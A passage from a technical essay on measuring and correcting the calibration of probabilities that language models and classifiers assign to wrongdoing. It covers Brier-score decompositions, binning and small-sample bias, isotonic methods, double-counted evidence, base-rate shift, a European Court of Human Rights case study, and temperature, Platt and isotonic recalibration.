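The reliability term is the model's score minus the recalibrated score, 0.28375 − 0.12625 = 0.1575. This is how much the model's score worsens because it gives its groups the wrong probabilities. The resolution term is the constant's score minus the recalibrated score, 0.25 − 0.12625 = 0.12375, which is how much the groups would improve on the constant if they had the right probabilities. The uncertainty term is the constant's score, 0.25. The recalibrated score is a somewhat optimistic forecast of what recalibration could achieve, since it uses the labels of the same cases it is scored on.

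This reading lets the tester choose a more demanding comparison than the overall base rate. Siegert does so with forecasts of European summer temperatures, which have a rising trend, using a relative of the Brier score for quantities such as temperature. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.043 degrees against a simple forecast based on the previous year. The reliability term was the same in both comparisons.

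The choice of comparison matters for judgements of wrongdoing. The earlier model gives 0.2 to every purchase and 0.8 to every medical decision, in a collection where 10 of 100 purchases and 90 of 100 medical decisions are wrongful. Its resolution is 0.16 out of a possible 0.25 when compared with the overall base rate, but zero when compared with a judge who knows the base rate in each field.

### Other proper scores

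The three-part split isn't peculiar to squared errors. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends it to every strictly proper score. Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the average penalty for stating *p* when the true share is *q*. Some of this penalty is unavoidable even for a forecaster who states *q*, and Bröcker calls that part the entropy, *e*(*q*) = *S*(*q*, *q*). The rest is the divergence, *d*(*p*, *q*) = *S*(*p*, *q*) − *e*(*q*), which is never negative if the score is proper. The average score is then

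Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × *d*(*p*ₖ, *s*ₖ) − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × *d*(*r*, *s*ₖ) + *e*(*r*).

For the Brier score, *d*(*p*, *q*) is (*p* − *q*)² and *e*(*q*) is *q*(1 − *q*), which gives Murphy's formula back.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. Its penalty is −ln *p* for a wrongful case and −ln(1 − *p*) for a benign one, so it grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero. The score for the 200 cases is about 0.80, which is the reliability term (0.381) minus the resolution term (0.275) plus the uncertainty term (0.693). This is again worse than the score of the judge who always says 0.5, which is 0.693. The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score when wrongdoing is rare. The model that gives every card payment a 1% chance of fraud has about 1.6 times the Brier score of one that states the true rate, but about seven times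 its logarithmic score.

The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single confident mistake can outweigh all the other predictions. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' comparison, one of the solar flare forecasts has an infinite logarithmic score but a better Brier score than a rival whose logarithmic score is finite. A language model that writes "0%" or "100%" also risks an infinite score, so testers who use the logarithmic score on written probabilities have to decide beforehand how to treat those answers.

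### The Yates decomposition

In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates published a different split, which needs no groups at all. It starts from the fact that an average squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. Expanding the variance gives

Brier = variance of *p* + variance of *y* − 2 × covariance of *p* and *y* + (average *p* − *r*)².

For the 200 cases this is 0.0206 + 0.25 − 0.0925 + 0.1056, which again equals 0.28375 before rounding. The variance of *y* is the uncertainty term. The last term compares the average stated probability with the base rate, and forecasters call it calibration-in-the-large. It makes up 0.1056 of the 0.1575 reliability term, so two-thirds of the model's miscalibration is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high.

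The covariance, like the resolution term, measures discrimination. For yes-or-no labels it equals *r*(1 − *r*) times the difference between the average stated probability in wrongful cases (0.9175 here) and in benign ones (0.7325). Unlike resolution, it can be negative, as it would be here if every probability were subtracted from 1, which would reverse the ranking.

Yates's terms are harder to turn into advice. Reducing the variance of the stated probabilities seems to lower the score, but a model that reduced it to zero would always state the same number and lose its covariance with the labels too. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) rewrites the formula as three nonnegative parts: a mismatch between the spread of the probabilities and the spread of the labels, a shortfall in their correlation, and calibration-in-the-large. In the example,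 these are 0.127, 0.051 and 0.106.

The new version shows what a perfect score requires, but for a forecaster who can't foresee every outcome, the best spread is smaller than that of the labels. The recalibrated probabilities in the example are perfectly calibrated and have a standard deviation of 0.35, against 0.5 for the labels. Stretching them to match would raise the Brier score. Calibration-in-the-large is zero for any model whose overstatements and understatements cancel out, so it can't replace the reliability term. The Yates terms are a useful check on Murphy's when the grouping of cases is in doubt.

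### Choosing the bins

With written probabilities, a tester can often group the cases by value, as in the example. Token probabilities seldom repeat, so testers usually divide the scale into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat each bin as a group, with the average stated probability in the bin as its *p*ₖ.

The result can depend heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan drew the reliability diagram for one of the forecasting methods at Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three diagrams differed drastically. They had only 86 forecasts, but they cite reports of similar instability in calibration measures for large datasets. In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that the arbitrary choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

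Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 0.62 to 50 cases of which 52% are wrongful, and 0.68 to 50 cases of which 78% are wrongful. The model is 0.10 too high on the first group and 0.10 too low on the second. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average stated probability of 0.65 and an observed share of 65%, so its calibration error is zero.

Bins also break Murphy's formula, because the derivation assumed that all the cases in a group have the same stated probability. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, work out what is missing. The full formula is

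Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance.

The within-bin variance is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the average probability in its bin. The within-bin covariance, which includes a factor of 2, measures how strongly higher probabilities within a bin are associated with wrongful cases.

Putting all 200 cases into a single bin shows how large these terms can be. Reliability is then (0.825 − 0.5)² = 0.1056, resolution is zero and uncertainty is 0.25. The sum is 0.3556, about 25% above the true Brier score. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.0206 and subtracting the within-bin covariance of 0.0925 gives the true score of 0.28375. These numbers match the Yates decomposition because the five-term formula reduces to it when there is only one bin. Stephenson and colleagues also found that the three-term sum was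 up to 25% too high when they used few bins, in an example with 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual.

With ten or more bins, the gap is usually small. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, used ten equal bins for 350 predictions per agent and found gaps of at most about 0.002. It describes the gap as bounded by the within-bin variance, but this is not true in general because Prati and Johari's formula for the gap also contains the covariance. In the single-bin version of the example, the gap is 0.072 and the within-bin variance is only 0.021.

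Researchers also disagree about where the leftover belongs. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution because recalibration can't easily remove it. They found that the resulting "generalized resolution" depended much less on the number of bins. Siegert's method, which uses score differences, includes the leftover in the reliability term. For the 200 cases in one bin, the reliability term would be 0.106 by Stephenson's method and 0.034 by Siegert's. A published reliability term is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the bins and the method.

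### Small samples

Narrow bins avoid these problems but leave few cases in each, and small groups make every model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 0.7 to 20 cases. On average 14 will be wrongful, but the observed share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and deviations from 0.7 in either direction count as error. If such a model had ten groups of 20 cases, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, its reliability term would average about 0.008 and its ECE about 0.07, although both are truly zero. Quadrupling the number of groups without adding cases would make the false reliability term about four times as large.

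According to Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, the standard formulas overestimate reliability, underestimate uncertainty and may err in either direction on resolution. They prove that no decomposition can remove the bias entirely, and propose one that reduces it. Their correction estimates how much of the scatter in the observed shares is due to chance:

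*c* = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ*s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1),

leaving out any group with a single case. The tester subtracts *c* from both reliability and resolution, then adds *r*(1 − *r*)/(*N* − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty. For the 200-case example, *c* is 0.0019.

| Term | Standard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.1575 | 0.1556 |
| Resolution | 0.1238 | 0.1231 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2513 |
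| Brier score | 0.28375 | 0.28375 |

The correction barely matters here because the example has only three large groups and gross miscalibration. It matters more when a model is nearly calibrated or uses many different values. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested it on artificial forecasts with six different values and a known reliability term of 0.034. Over 100 trials of 250 forecasts each, the standard formula overestimated reliability by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one underestimated it by 0.0012. The correction reduced the average error in resolution from 0.0032 to 0.0003. Corrected terms can be negative, even though the true values never are. A slightly negative reliability term means the data show no sign of miscalibration.

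### Letting the data choose the groups

Some newer methods, such as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's CORP, avoid fixed bins. CORP assumes only that the true share of wrongful cases doesn't fall as the stated probability rises. It starts with each distinct stated probability as its own group, in increasing order. Wherever a group has a lower observed share than the group before it, CORP merges the two and uses their joint share, and it repeats this until no share is lower than the one before. For example, if four equally large groups have shares of 10%, 30%, 20% and 85%, it merges the middle two into one with a share of 25%. Statisticians call the result an isotonic regression. The remaining groups serve as the bins, so the tester doesn't have to choose them.

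The method then uses the merged shares as the recalibrated probabilities and takes differences between scores, as Siegert does. In the 200-case example, the observed shares already rise from 10% to 20% to 85%, so no groups need merging and the terms equal Murphy's. The terms differ for the reversed version of the model, whose shares fall from 85% to 20% to 10% as the stated probability rises. All three groups merge into one with a share of 50%, which reduces the sorting term from 0.12375 to zero. The isotonic version therefore gives no credit for a reversed ranking, which makes it closer to AUC in this respect.

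In the solar flare comparison, the forecast from Trinity College Dublin had a slightly worse Brier score than the Korean Space Weather Agency's (0.193 against 0.184). The split shows that the Dublin forecast sorted the days better (0.052 against 0.035) and scored worse overall only because its calibration error was larger (0.034 against 0.007). The Korean forecast is therefore the better choice for use as it stands, but someone able to recalibrate would probably do better with Dublin's.

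The assumption of a rising share can hide some miscalibration. Prati and Johari prove that neither isotonic term can exceed Murphy's corresponding term when both start from the same distinct values. If the true share falls between two values, so that cases at 0.7 are wrongful less often than cases at 0.6, the method treats the difference as noise and counts part of the miscalibration as weaker sorting. This seems a reasonable trade for most models, but a tester with many cases at each value can look at the shares directly.

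Chance variation remains however the cases are grouped, so a reliability diagram also needs to show how far its points could fall from the diagonal by chance. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan draw *consistency bands* around the diagonal. They assume that the stated probabilities are right, generate artificial labels from them many times, and mark the range that contains 90% of the resulting curves. A rough calculation is enough for the 200-case example. If 0.80 were right, about 40 cases in that group would be wrongful, with a standard deviation of 2.8, but only 10 are. The group at 0.95 is closest to the diagonal, but its 85 wrongful cases are still more than four standard deviations below the expected 95.

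Both the bands and this calculation assume that the cases are independent. Fifty payments that the same manager approved may all be fraudulent or all be honest, in which case they provide little more evidence about calibration than one payment would. A tester with such data should resample whole managers rather than single payments and expect much wider bands.

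## Why good ranking can come with wrong probabilities

Ranking depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, whereas calibration depends on their values. Many things change the values without changing their order, so a model can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities.

Ranking and calibration also require different information. Suppose a model reads the files on two payments, one with a forged invoice and the other with a missing receipt. It can rank the first as more suspicious from the files alone. Whether it should give that payment a probability of 0.95 or 0.6 depends on facts outside the files, such as how common fraud is among the payments under review and how strict the labellers are. A model that has to guess those facts may well assign the wrong probabilities even when it ranks the payments correctly.

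Calibration and ranking can also differ in ordinary classifiers. In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), support vector machines had the second-best average rank on a calibration statistic, but they and logistic regression came 15th to 17th on AUC. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated from a model's unfinished reasoning whether its final answer would be right. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, their simplest method improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a moving average, but its AUC was 0.107 below that of the best competing method.

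How much wrong probabilities matter depends on how the scores are used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUC less useful for deployment because it ignores the size of the numbers. But Gulati and Wunder point out that a team that can review only a fixed number of cases selects the same ones after any strictly increasing change to the scores. The values themselves matter when somebody reads them or compares them with a fixed cut-off.

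Ranking and calibration can also fail together. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026), every test configuration with an AUC of at least 0.94 had an ECE of at most 0.09, while every configuration with an AUC below 0.88 had an ECE between 0.18 and 0.37. When wrongful and benign cases become hard to tell apart, the observed share of wrongful cases at each predicted probability moves towards the base rate, and a model whose probabilities stay extreme becomes overconfident. Poor ranking is therefore one cause of poor calibration, but the causes below can operate even when the ranking is good.

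### Suspicion and overconfidence

Odds make these two errors easier to describe. The odds of wrongdoing are the probability divided by 1 minus the probability, so 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 and 0.5 to odds of 1. A generally suspicious model multiplies the correct odds by the same factor in every case. An overconfident model raises the correct odds to a power above 1, which pushes high probabilities towards 1 and low ones towards 0. The table uses a factor of 4 and a power of 2.

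| Observed share wrongful | Stated by a suspicious model | Stated by an overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Both columns rank the cases in the same order as the first column. In a reliability diagram, the suspicious model's points all lie below the diagonal. The overconfident model's points lie below it on the right and above it on the left, so its average stated probability can equal the base rate.

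A model can have both problems, or one of them together with the opposite of the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* separates them by fitting a curve with one parameter for each. A simple version is

ln(stated odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(observed odds),

where a positive *a* means suspicion and a *b* above 1 means overconfidence. For the 200-case example, a line through the three points, weighted by the number of cases, has *a* of about 1.9 and *b* of about 0.6. Conduct with an even chance of being wrongful would get a stated probability of about 0.87, so the model is very suspicious. But *b* is below 1, which means that its probabilities are too close together rather than too extreme.

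Real models can flag too many items as harmful or too few. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, flagged 92% of the harmful items and 85% of the benign ones, so only 52% of what it flagged was harmful. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama's calibration error, measured on its confidence in its verdicts, was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Splitting the items by their true label exaggerates this contrast, because even a calibrated model is always wrong about the benign items it flags. Llama's error over all items, which avoids this problem, was still very large at 0.368.

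A model that is too quick to suspect wrongdoing also overcounts it. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of British police incident logs, and a correction based on human review cut the estimate to 5.0%. In the money-laundering data of *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), language models flagged between 1.7 and 3 times as many transactions as were illicit. A calibrated model that flagged only transactions more likely than not to be illicit would be right at least half the time, so it couldn't flag more than twice as many as were illicit. Ratios above 2 therefore mean that the models either overstated the probability or flagged transactions to which they gave a probability below one half.

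Overconfidence often comes from training that rewards the most likely answer, as in Wagner and Abend's example of the biased coin. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text, in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. On a three-way hate speech task, Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 45.5% of its answers, but only 67.4% of those were right. These figures are based on confidence in the verdict, so they don't distinguish overconfidence from suspicion.

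### Counting the same evidence more than once

Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to combine evidence. Let *W* mean that the conduct is wrongful, *B* that it is benign, and *E* the evidence. Then P(*W* | *E*) = P(*E* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*E*), and the same holds with *B* in place of *W*. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(*E*):

P(*W* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*W*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E* | *W*) / P(*E* | *B*)]

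posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears in wrongful cases than in benign ones. Multiplying the ratios of several pieces is valid only if the pieces are independent within the wrongful cases and within the benign ones.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The second copy gives him no new evidence. Two different papers that rely on the same wire report would provide some additional evidence, but less than two independent investigations would.

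The same error can occur without literal copying. *ANCHOR* (2026) proves that signs with a shared hidden cause are correlated, so treating them as independent can make the result overconfident. Suppose 50% of fraudulent payments and 10% of honest ones come from rushed orders. A missing purchase order and a weekend payment date each occur in 90% of rushed orders and 10% of others, and the two signs are independent within each group. Each sign then occurs in 50% of fraudulent payments and 18% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Multiplying the ratios for the two signs gives 7.7. But both signs occur together in 41% of fraudulent payments and 9% of honest ones, so the correct ratio is 4.6. If the prior odds are even, the probability of fraud should be 0.82, but multiplying the ratios gives 0.89.

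*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how well models handle such dependence. It gave each model six reports from two sources, and told it that any one report was right 65% of the time and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if they are independent, as one if they are copies, and as 1.70 if their correlation is 0.3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as 2.9 reports, which raises a justified probability of 0.65 to about 0.86 when the prior odds are even. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, counting three with a correlation of 0.3 as 0.67 instead of 1.70.

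The best models can do this calculation when somebody describes the dependence precisely, but a company's files seldom include such a description. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. A note explaining that all the reports came from one wire story lowered the 90% only to 82%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found that layout also matters, since splitting the same content into separate records shifted the results by 10 to 33 percentage points.

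If a model started from even odds and counted all the evidence in every case twice, it would square the correct odds. This would produce the overconfident pattern without changing the order of the cases. In practice, some cases contain more repetition than others, which also makes the ranking worse. Suppose ten articles repeat one accusation with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the model counts each article as separate evidence, the combined ratio is 1,024, and the case outranks one with two independent witnesses whose ratios are 4 each, or 16 together. A tester can check for this by drawing one reliability diagram for cases with many overlapping reports and another for the rest.

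### A base rate that differs between test and use

The odds formula also explains why a model can be well calibrated in a test and badly calibrated in use. Suppose the base rate changes but the model gives each stated probability to the same share of wrongful cases and the same share of benign cases as before. The likelihood ratio of every stated probability then stays the same, and only the prior odds change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the resulting rule:

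new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

In the 200-case example, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to 85% of wrongful cases and 15% of benign ones, so the likelihood ratio for that score is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Half the cases are wrongful, so the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are about 5.67, which is a probability of 85%. If only 1 case in 100 is wrongful, the prior odds are 1/99 and the posterior odds are 5.67/99, or about 0.057, which is a probability of about 5.4%.

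| Stated probability | Likelihood ratio | Wrongful cases | Benign cases | Share wrongful at 1 in 100 | Share wrongful at 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.67 | 85 | 1,485 | 5.4% | 85% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 10 | 3,960 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 5 | 4,455 | 0.11% | 10% |

The AUC is still 0.8625, but the ECE rises from 0.325 to 0.724. Probabilities of 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated in the test, but even these would have an ECE of 0.247 in use.

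A very good detector has the same problem. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses a dataset of 284,807 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Its detector catches 83% of the fraud and flags 0.1% of honest transactions, a likelihood ratio of 830. If half the transactions in a test set were fraudulent, 99.9% of the detector's flags would be correct, but at the real base rate of 0.17%, about 59% would be correct.

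When wrongdoing is rarer in use than in the test, all the points of the reliability diagram fall below the diagonal, as they do for a suspicious model. A suspicious model behaves much like one that assumes too high a base rate. Dividing the suspicious model's stated odds by the likelihood ratio gives the base rate, expressed as odds, at which each probability would be correct. In the example, these base rates convert to probabilities of 0.77 for the group at 0.95, 0.94 for the group at 0.80 and 0.93 for the group at 0.60. A wrong base rate alone would have given the same figure for all three groups, so it can't be the model's only error.

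Iqbal and colleagues estimate a model's "implicit prior", the base rate implied by its predictions, by averaging those predictions over a sample. The average for the 200 cases is 0.825. On two datasets of requests to digital assistants, the models' implicit priors nearly matched the real mix of classes. On hate speech, the priors assigned 23 to 27 percentage points of probability to the wrong classes.

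They also found that moderate changes in the mix of classes mattered less than the calibration error the models already had. Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, Jev's calibration error grew at most one percentage point more than that of a classifier trained for the task. This is reassuring for ordinary fluctuations, such as more complaints after a service outage, but much less so when half the test set is wrongful and wrongdoing is a hundred or a thousand times rarer in use.

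### A test on human rights cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of calibration getting much worse while ranking stays mostly intact. Saka works for JudicialMind, which sells legal AI, and tested a popular proposal in that industry to have a language model score each piece of evidence and combine the scores with formulas for uncertain reasoning.

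The data were 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, labeled by whether the Court found at least one violation, which it did in 89.8% of them. Saka drew a balanced sample of 100 cases with a violation and 100 without, and gave the facts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model returned an overall probability of a violation and a score from 0 to 1 for every paragraph. The cases averaged about 20 to 25 paragraphs.

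| Model and method | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, overall probability | 0.830 | 0.197 | 0.158 |
| Opus 4.8, paragraph scores through the formulas | 0.816 | 0.451 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.5, overall probability | 0.851 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.5, paragraph scores through the formulas | 0.783 | 0.453 | 0.463 |

The formulas barely changed the AUC for Opus, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. The AUC fell more for GPT-5.5, so the formulas probably made its ranking somewhat worse. The Brier scores more than doubled for both models and became far worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5. The paragraph scores did not cause this, because simply averaging those from Opus gave a Brier score of 0.205 and an ECE of 0.160.

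Saka attributes the damage to a "prior mismatch", in which the 89.8% base rate pulled the probabilities towards violation, the majority class. The Brier score and ECE can't confirm that direction, because on a balanced sample both approach 0.5 whether nearly all the probabilities are close to 1 or nearly all are close to 0.

The odds formula itself has the opposite effect. It starts from the prior odds of 0.898/0.102, or about 8.8, and multiplies them, for each paragraph, by the odds of the paragraph's score divided by 8.8. The base rate therefore raises the odds once and lowers them once per paragraph, so any paragraph scored below 0.898 counts as evidence against a violation. A score of 0.80 multiplies the odds by 4/8.8, or about 0.45, and 25 such paragraphs would reduce the probability of a violation to about 1 in 40 million.

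Saka's own worked example shows this. An elderly man had asked the domestic courts to recognise him as a child's father, and they rejected the claim as out of time. The Court found a violation. Opus gave the case an overall probability of 0.70 and scored all nine paragraphs on the side of a violation. Four scores were above 0.898 (0.91, 0.92 and two of 0.97) and five were below it (0.56, 0.58, two of 0.70, and 0.81). The scores average 0.79, but the formula turns them into 0.121. Saka also reports that the formula reduced 96% of posteriors on long cases to exactly 0.000. The 89.8% was indeed the wrong reference point, but it pulled the results towards "no violation". The combined system also used a second formula, so the odds formula may not account for all of the error.

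The formula suits scores that already include the base rate, where an irrelevant paragraph gets 0.898. There is no reason to expect a language model told to use the whole range from 0 to 1 to score paragraphs that way. Replacing 0.898 with 0.5 wouldn't have been enough. The nine scores would then give odds of about 5 million to one in favour of a violation, because the formula treats nine paragraphs about the same dispute as independent evidence.

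A separate test used a simple word-frequency model to score the paragraphs for all 1,000 cases. The last row of the table adds a judge who gives every case the base rate.

| Way of combining the paragraph scores | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.834 | 0.111 |
| Belief propagation (discounts overlapping evidence) | 0.820 | 0.198 |
| Bayesian odds | 0.817 | 0.222 |
| Highest score | 0.755 | 0.140 |
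| Dempster–Shafer (allows for uncommitted belief) | 0.541 | 0.150 |
| Always 0.898 | 0.5 | 0.092 |

Dempster–Shafer has a better Brier score than belief propagation, even though it ranks cases barely better than chance. Because nine in ten cases are violations, a method can earn a fairly good score by giving nearly every case a high probability, whether or not it picks the right cases. The constant judge beats all five methods. Belief propagation scores badly despite sorting cases reasonably well, because its miscalibration adds 0.198 to its Brier score and its sorting subtracts only 0.092, for a net penalty of 0.106.

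The study covers one court and one kind of outcome, and the models may have seen some of the judgments in training. The facts also come from the judgments themselves, which the Court wrote knowing the result. These limits make the AUC of 0.83 a less reliable measure of how well the models predict rulings. They matter less for comparing the formulas with the simple average, since both used the same paragraph scores. Even without the formulas, probabilities calibrated on the balanced sample would be too low for the Court's usual mix of cases, where a predicted 0.70 should be about 0.95.

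### Calibrated overall and wrong within each kind

The opposite combination, good calibration with poor ranking, can hide large errors about particular kinds of conduct. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 100 possible frauds, of which 80 are wrongful, and to each of 100 possible privacy breaches, of which 20 are wrongful. Half of the 200 cases are wrongful, so the judge's single point lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and its ECE is zero. In separate diagrams, the point lies 0.3 above the diagonal for fraud, where the judge's probability is too low, and 0.3 below it for privacy breaches, where the probability is too high.

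This calibration also depends on the mix of cases. With 50 possible frauds and 150 possible privacy breaches, 70 of the 200 cases would be wrongful, or 35%. The judge's average probability would then be 15 percentage points too high, even though the judge and the share of wrongful cases within each kind had stayed the same.

Giving 0.8 to the frauds and 0.2 to the privacy cases would correct both errors. It would also raise the pooled AUC from 0.5 to 0.80, though the AUC within each kind would stay at 0.5. Separate corrections for each kind can improve ranking because they move one kind's cases past another's, which a single increasing curve applied to all the probabilities can't do. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) found the same effect in predictions of whether students would answer exercises correctly. On one dataset, the AUC was 0.681 with one overall correction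 and as high as 0.709 with a separate correction for each exercise.

Differences in score level between kinds of case can reverse a comparison between models. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 239 pairs of scores in which one score ranked cases better than the other within every task. In 66 of these pairs, mixing the tasks could reverse the order. Putting the scores for each task on a common scale removed all 66 reversals without changing the ranking within any task. The claim that AUC does not change with the base rate therefore holds only if the mix of kinds stays the same within both the wrongful and the benign cases.

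Calibration error often differs greatly between kinds of task, so an average across tasks can be far from the error on each one. Iqbal and colleagues found that every model they used without task-specific training had an ECE of at most 0.020 on one set of requests to digital assistants and at least 0.214 on hate speech.

An overall test says least about small groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves a bound that makes this precise. Suppose a judge gives every case in some group a probability of at least 0.5. Let *g* be the group's share of the whole collection, and let *e* be the largest amount by which the group's errors could lower the average outcome of the whole collection below the judge's average probability. The share of wrongful cases in the group is then at least

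0.5 − *e*/*g*.

For the privacy cases, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the share that is wrongful. If *e* were 0.02, at least 46% of a group that made up half the collection would have to be wrongful. With the same *e*, the bound for a group that made up 4% of the collection would be zero, so every accusation in it could be false.

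## Correcting the probabilities

A tester can often correct a model's probabilities without changing the model. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a better one, using a rule fitted to labelled cases. The simplest rules have one adjustable number, while the most flexible can follow almost any rising curve. The choice of rule depends on the kind of error the model makes and how many labelled cases are available.

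### Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections

Temperature scaling works on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The method multiplies them by one positive constant *b*:

ln(new odds) = *b* × ln(stated odds).

A *b* below 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a *b* above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The "temperature" is 1/*b*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended the method for neural networks as the simplest correction and often the most effective. The method suits an overconfident model. For example, if a model's odds are the square of the correct odds, a *b* of 0.5 corrects them exactly.

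Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this type that never changes a model's verdict. This is an advantage for an accurate but overconfident classifier. With two classes, though, it also means that scaling cannot move a probability across 0.5. This is a problem for the model in the 200-case example, which gives probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 to groups where only 20% and 10% of cases are wrongful. The constant with the best logarithmic score is about 0.33, which turns 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.72, 0.61 and 0.53. No constant could bring the reliability term below 0.0625, because the two lower groups would stay at 0.5 or above.

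Platt scaling adds an offset *a*:

ln(new odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(stated odds).

This is a logistic regression with the model's log-odds as its only input. A negative offset lowers every probability, so it can correct a model that overestimates the probability that conduct is wrongful. For the 200 cases, the best fit has *a* = −3.42 and *b* = 1.72, which gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.26 and 0.06. Adding the offset reverses the direction of the scaling, because the model's probabilities are too high and too close together, and temperature scaling alone could reduce the first error only by worsening the second. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) also found that temperature scaling alone often left systematic errors in the probabilities.

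Isotonic regression, the method behind CORP, does not use the formula and allows any map that never decreases. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes the method as finding the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared differences from the labels. In the example, each stated probability becomes the observed share.

| Correction | 0.95 becomes | 0.80 becomes | 0.60 becomes | Reliability term | Brier score |
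|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.1575 | 0.28375 |
| Temperature | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.097 | 0.223 |
| Platt | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| Isotonic | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12625 |

The AUC is 0.8625 in every row. Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, does almost as well as isotonic regression here. It would do badly if the true curve had a shape that no choice of *a* and *b* could match, for example if it were flat from 0.5 to 0.9 and then rose steeply.

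Neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can change written probabilities of 0% and 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. A tester can replace them with values such as 0.5% and 99.5% before fitting, or use isotonic regression, which treats them like any other values.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

If only the base rate differs between test and use, and the tester knows the new rate, they can correct the probabilities without new labels by multiplying the odds for each case by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. This adds the same constant to each case's log-odds.

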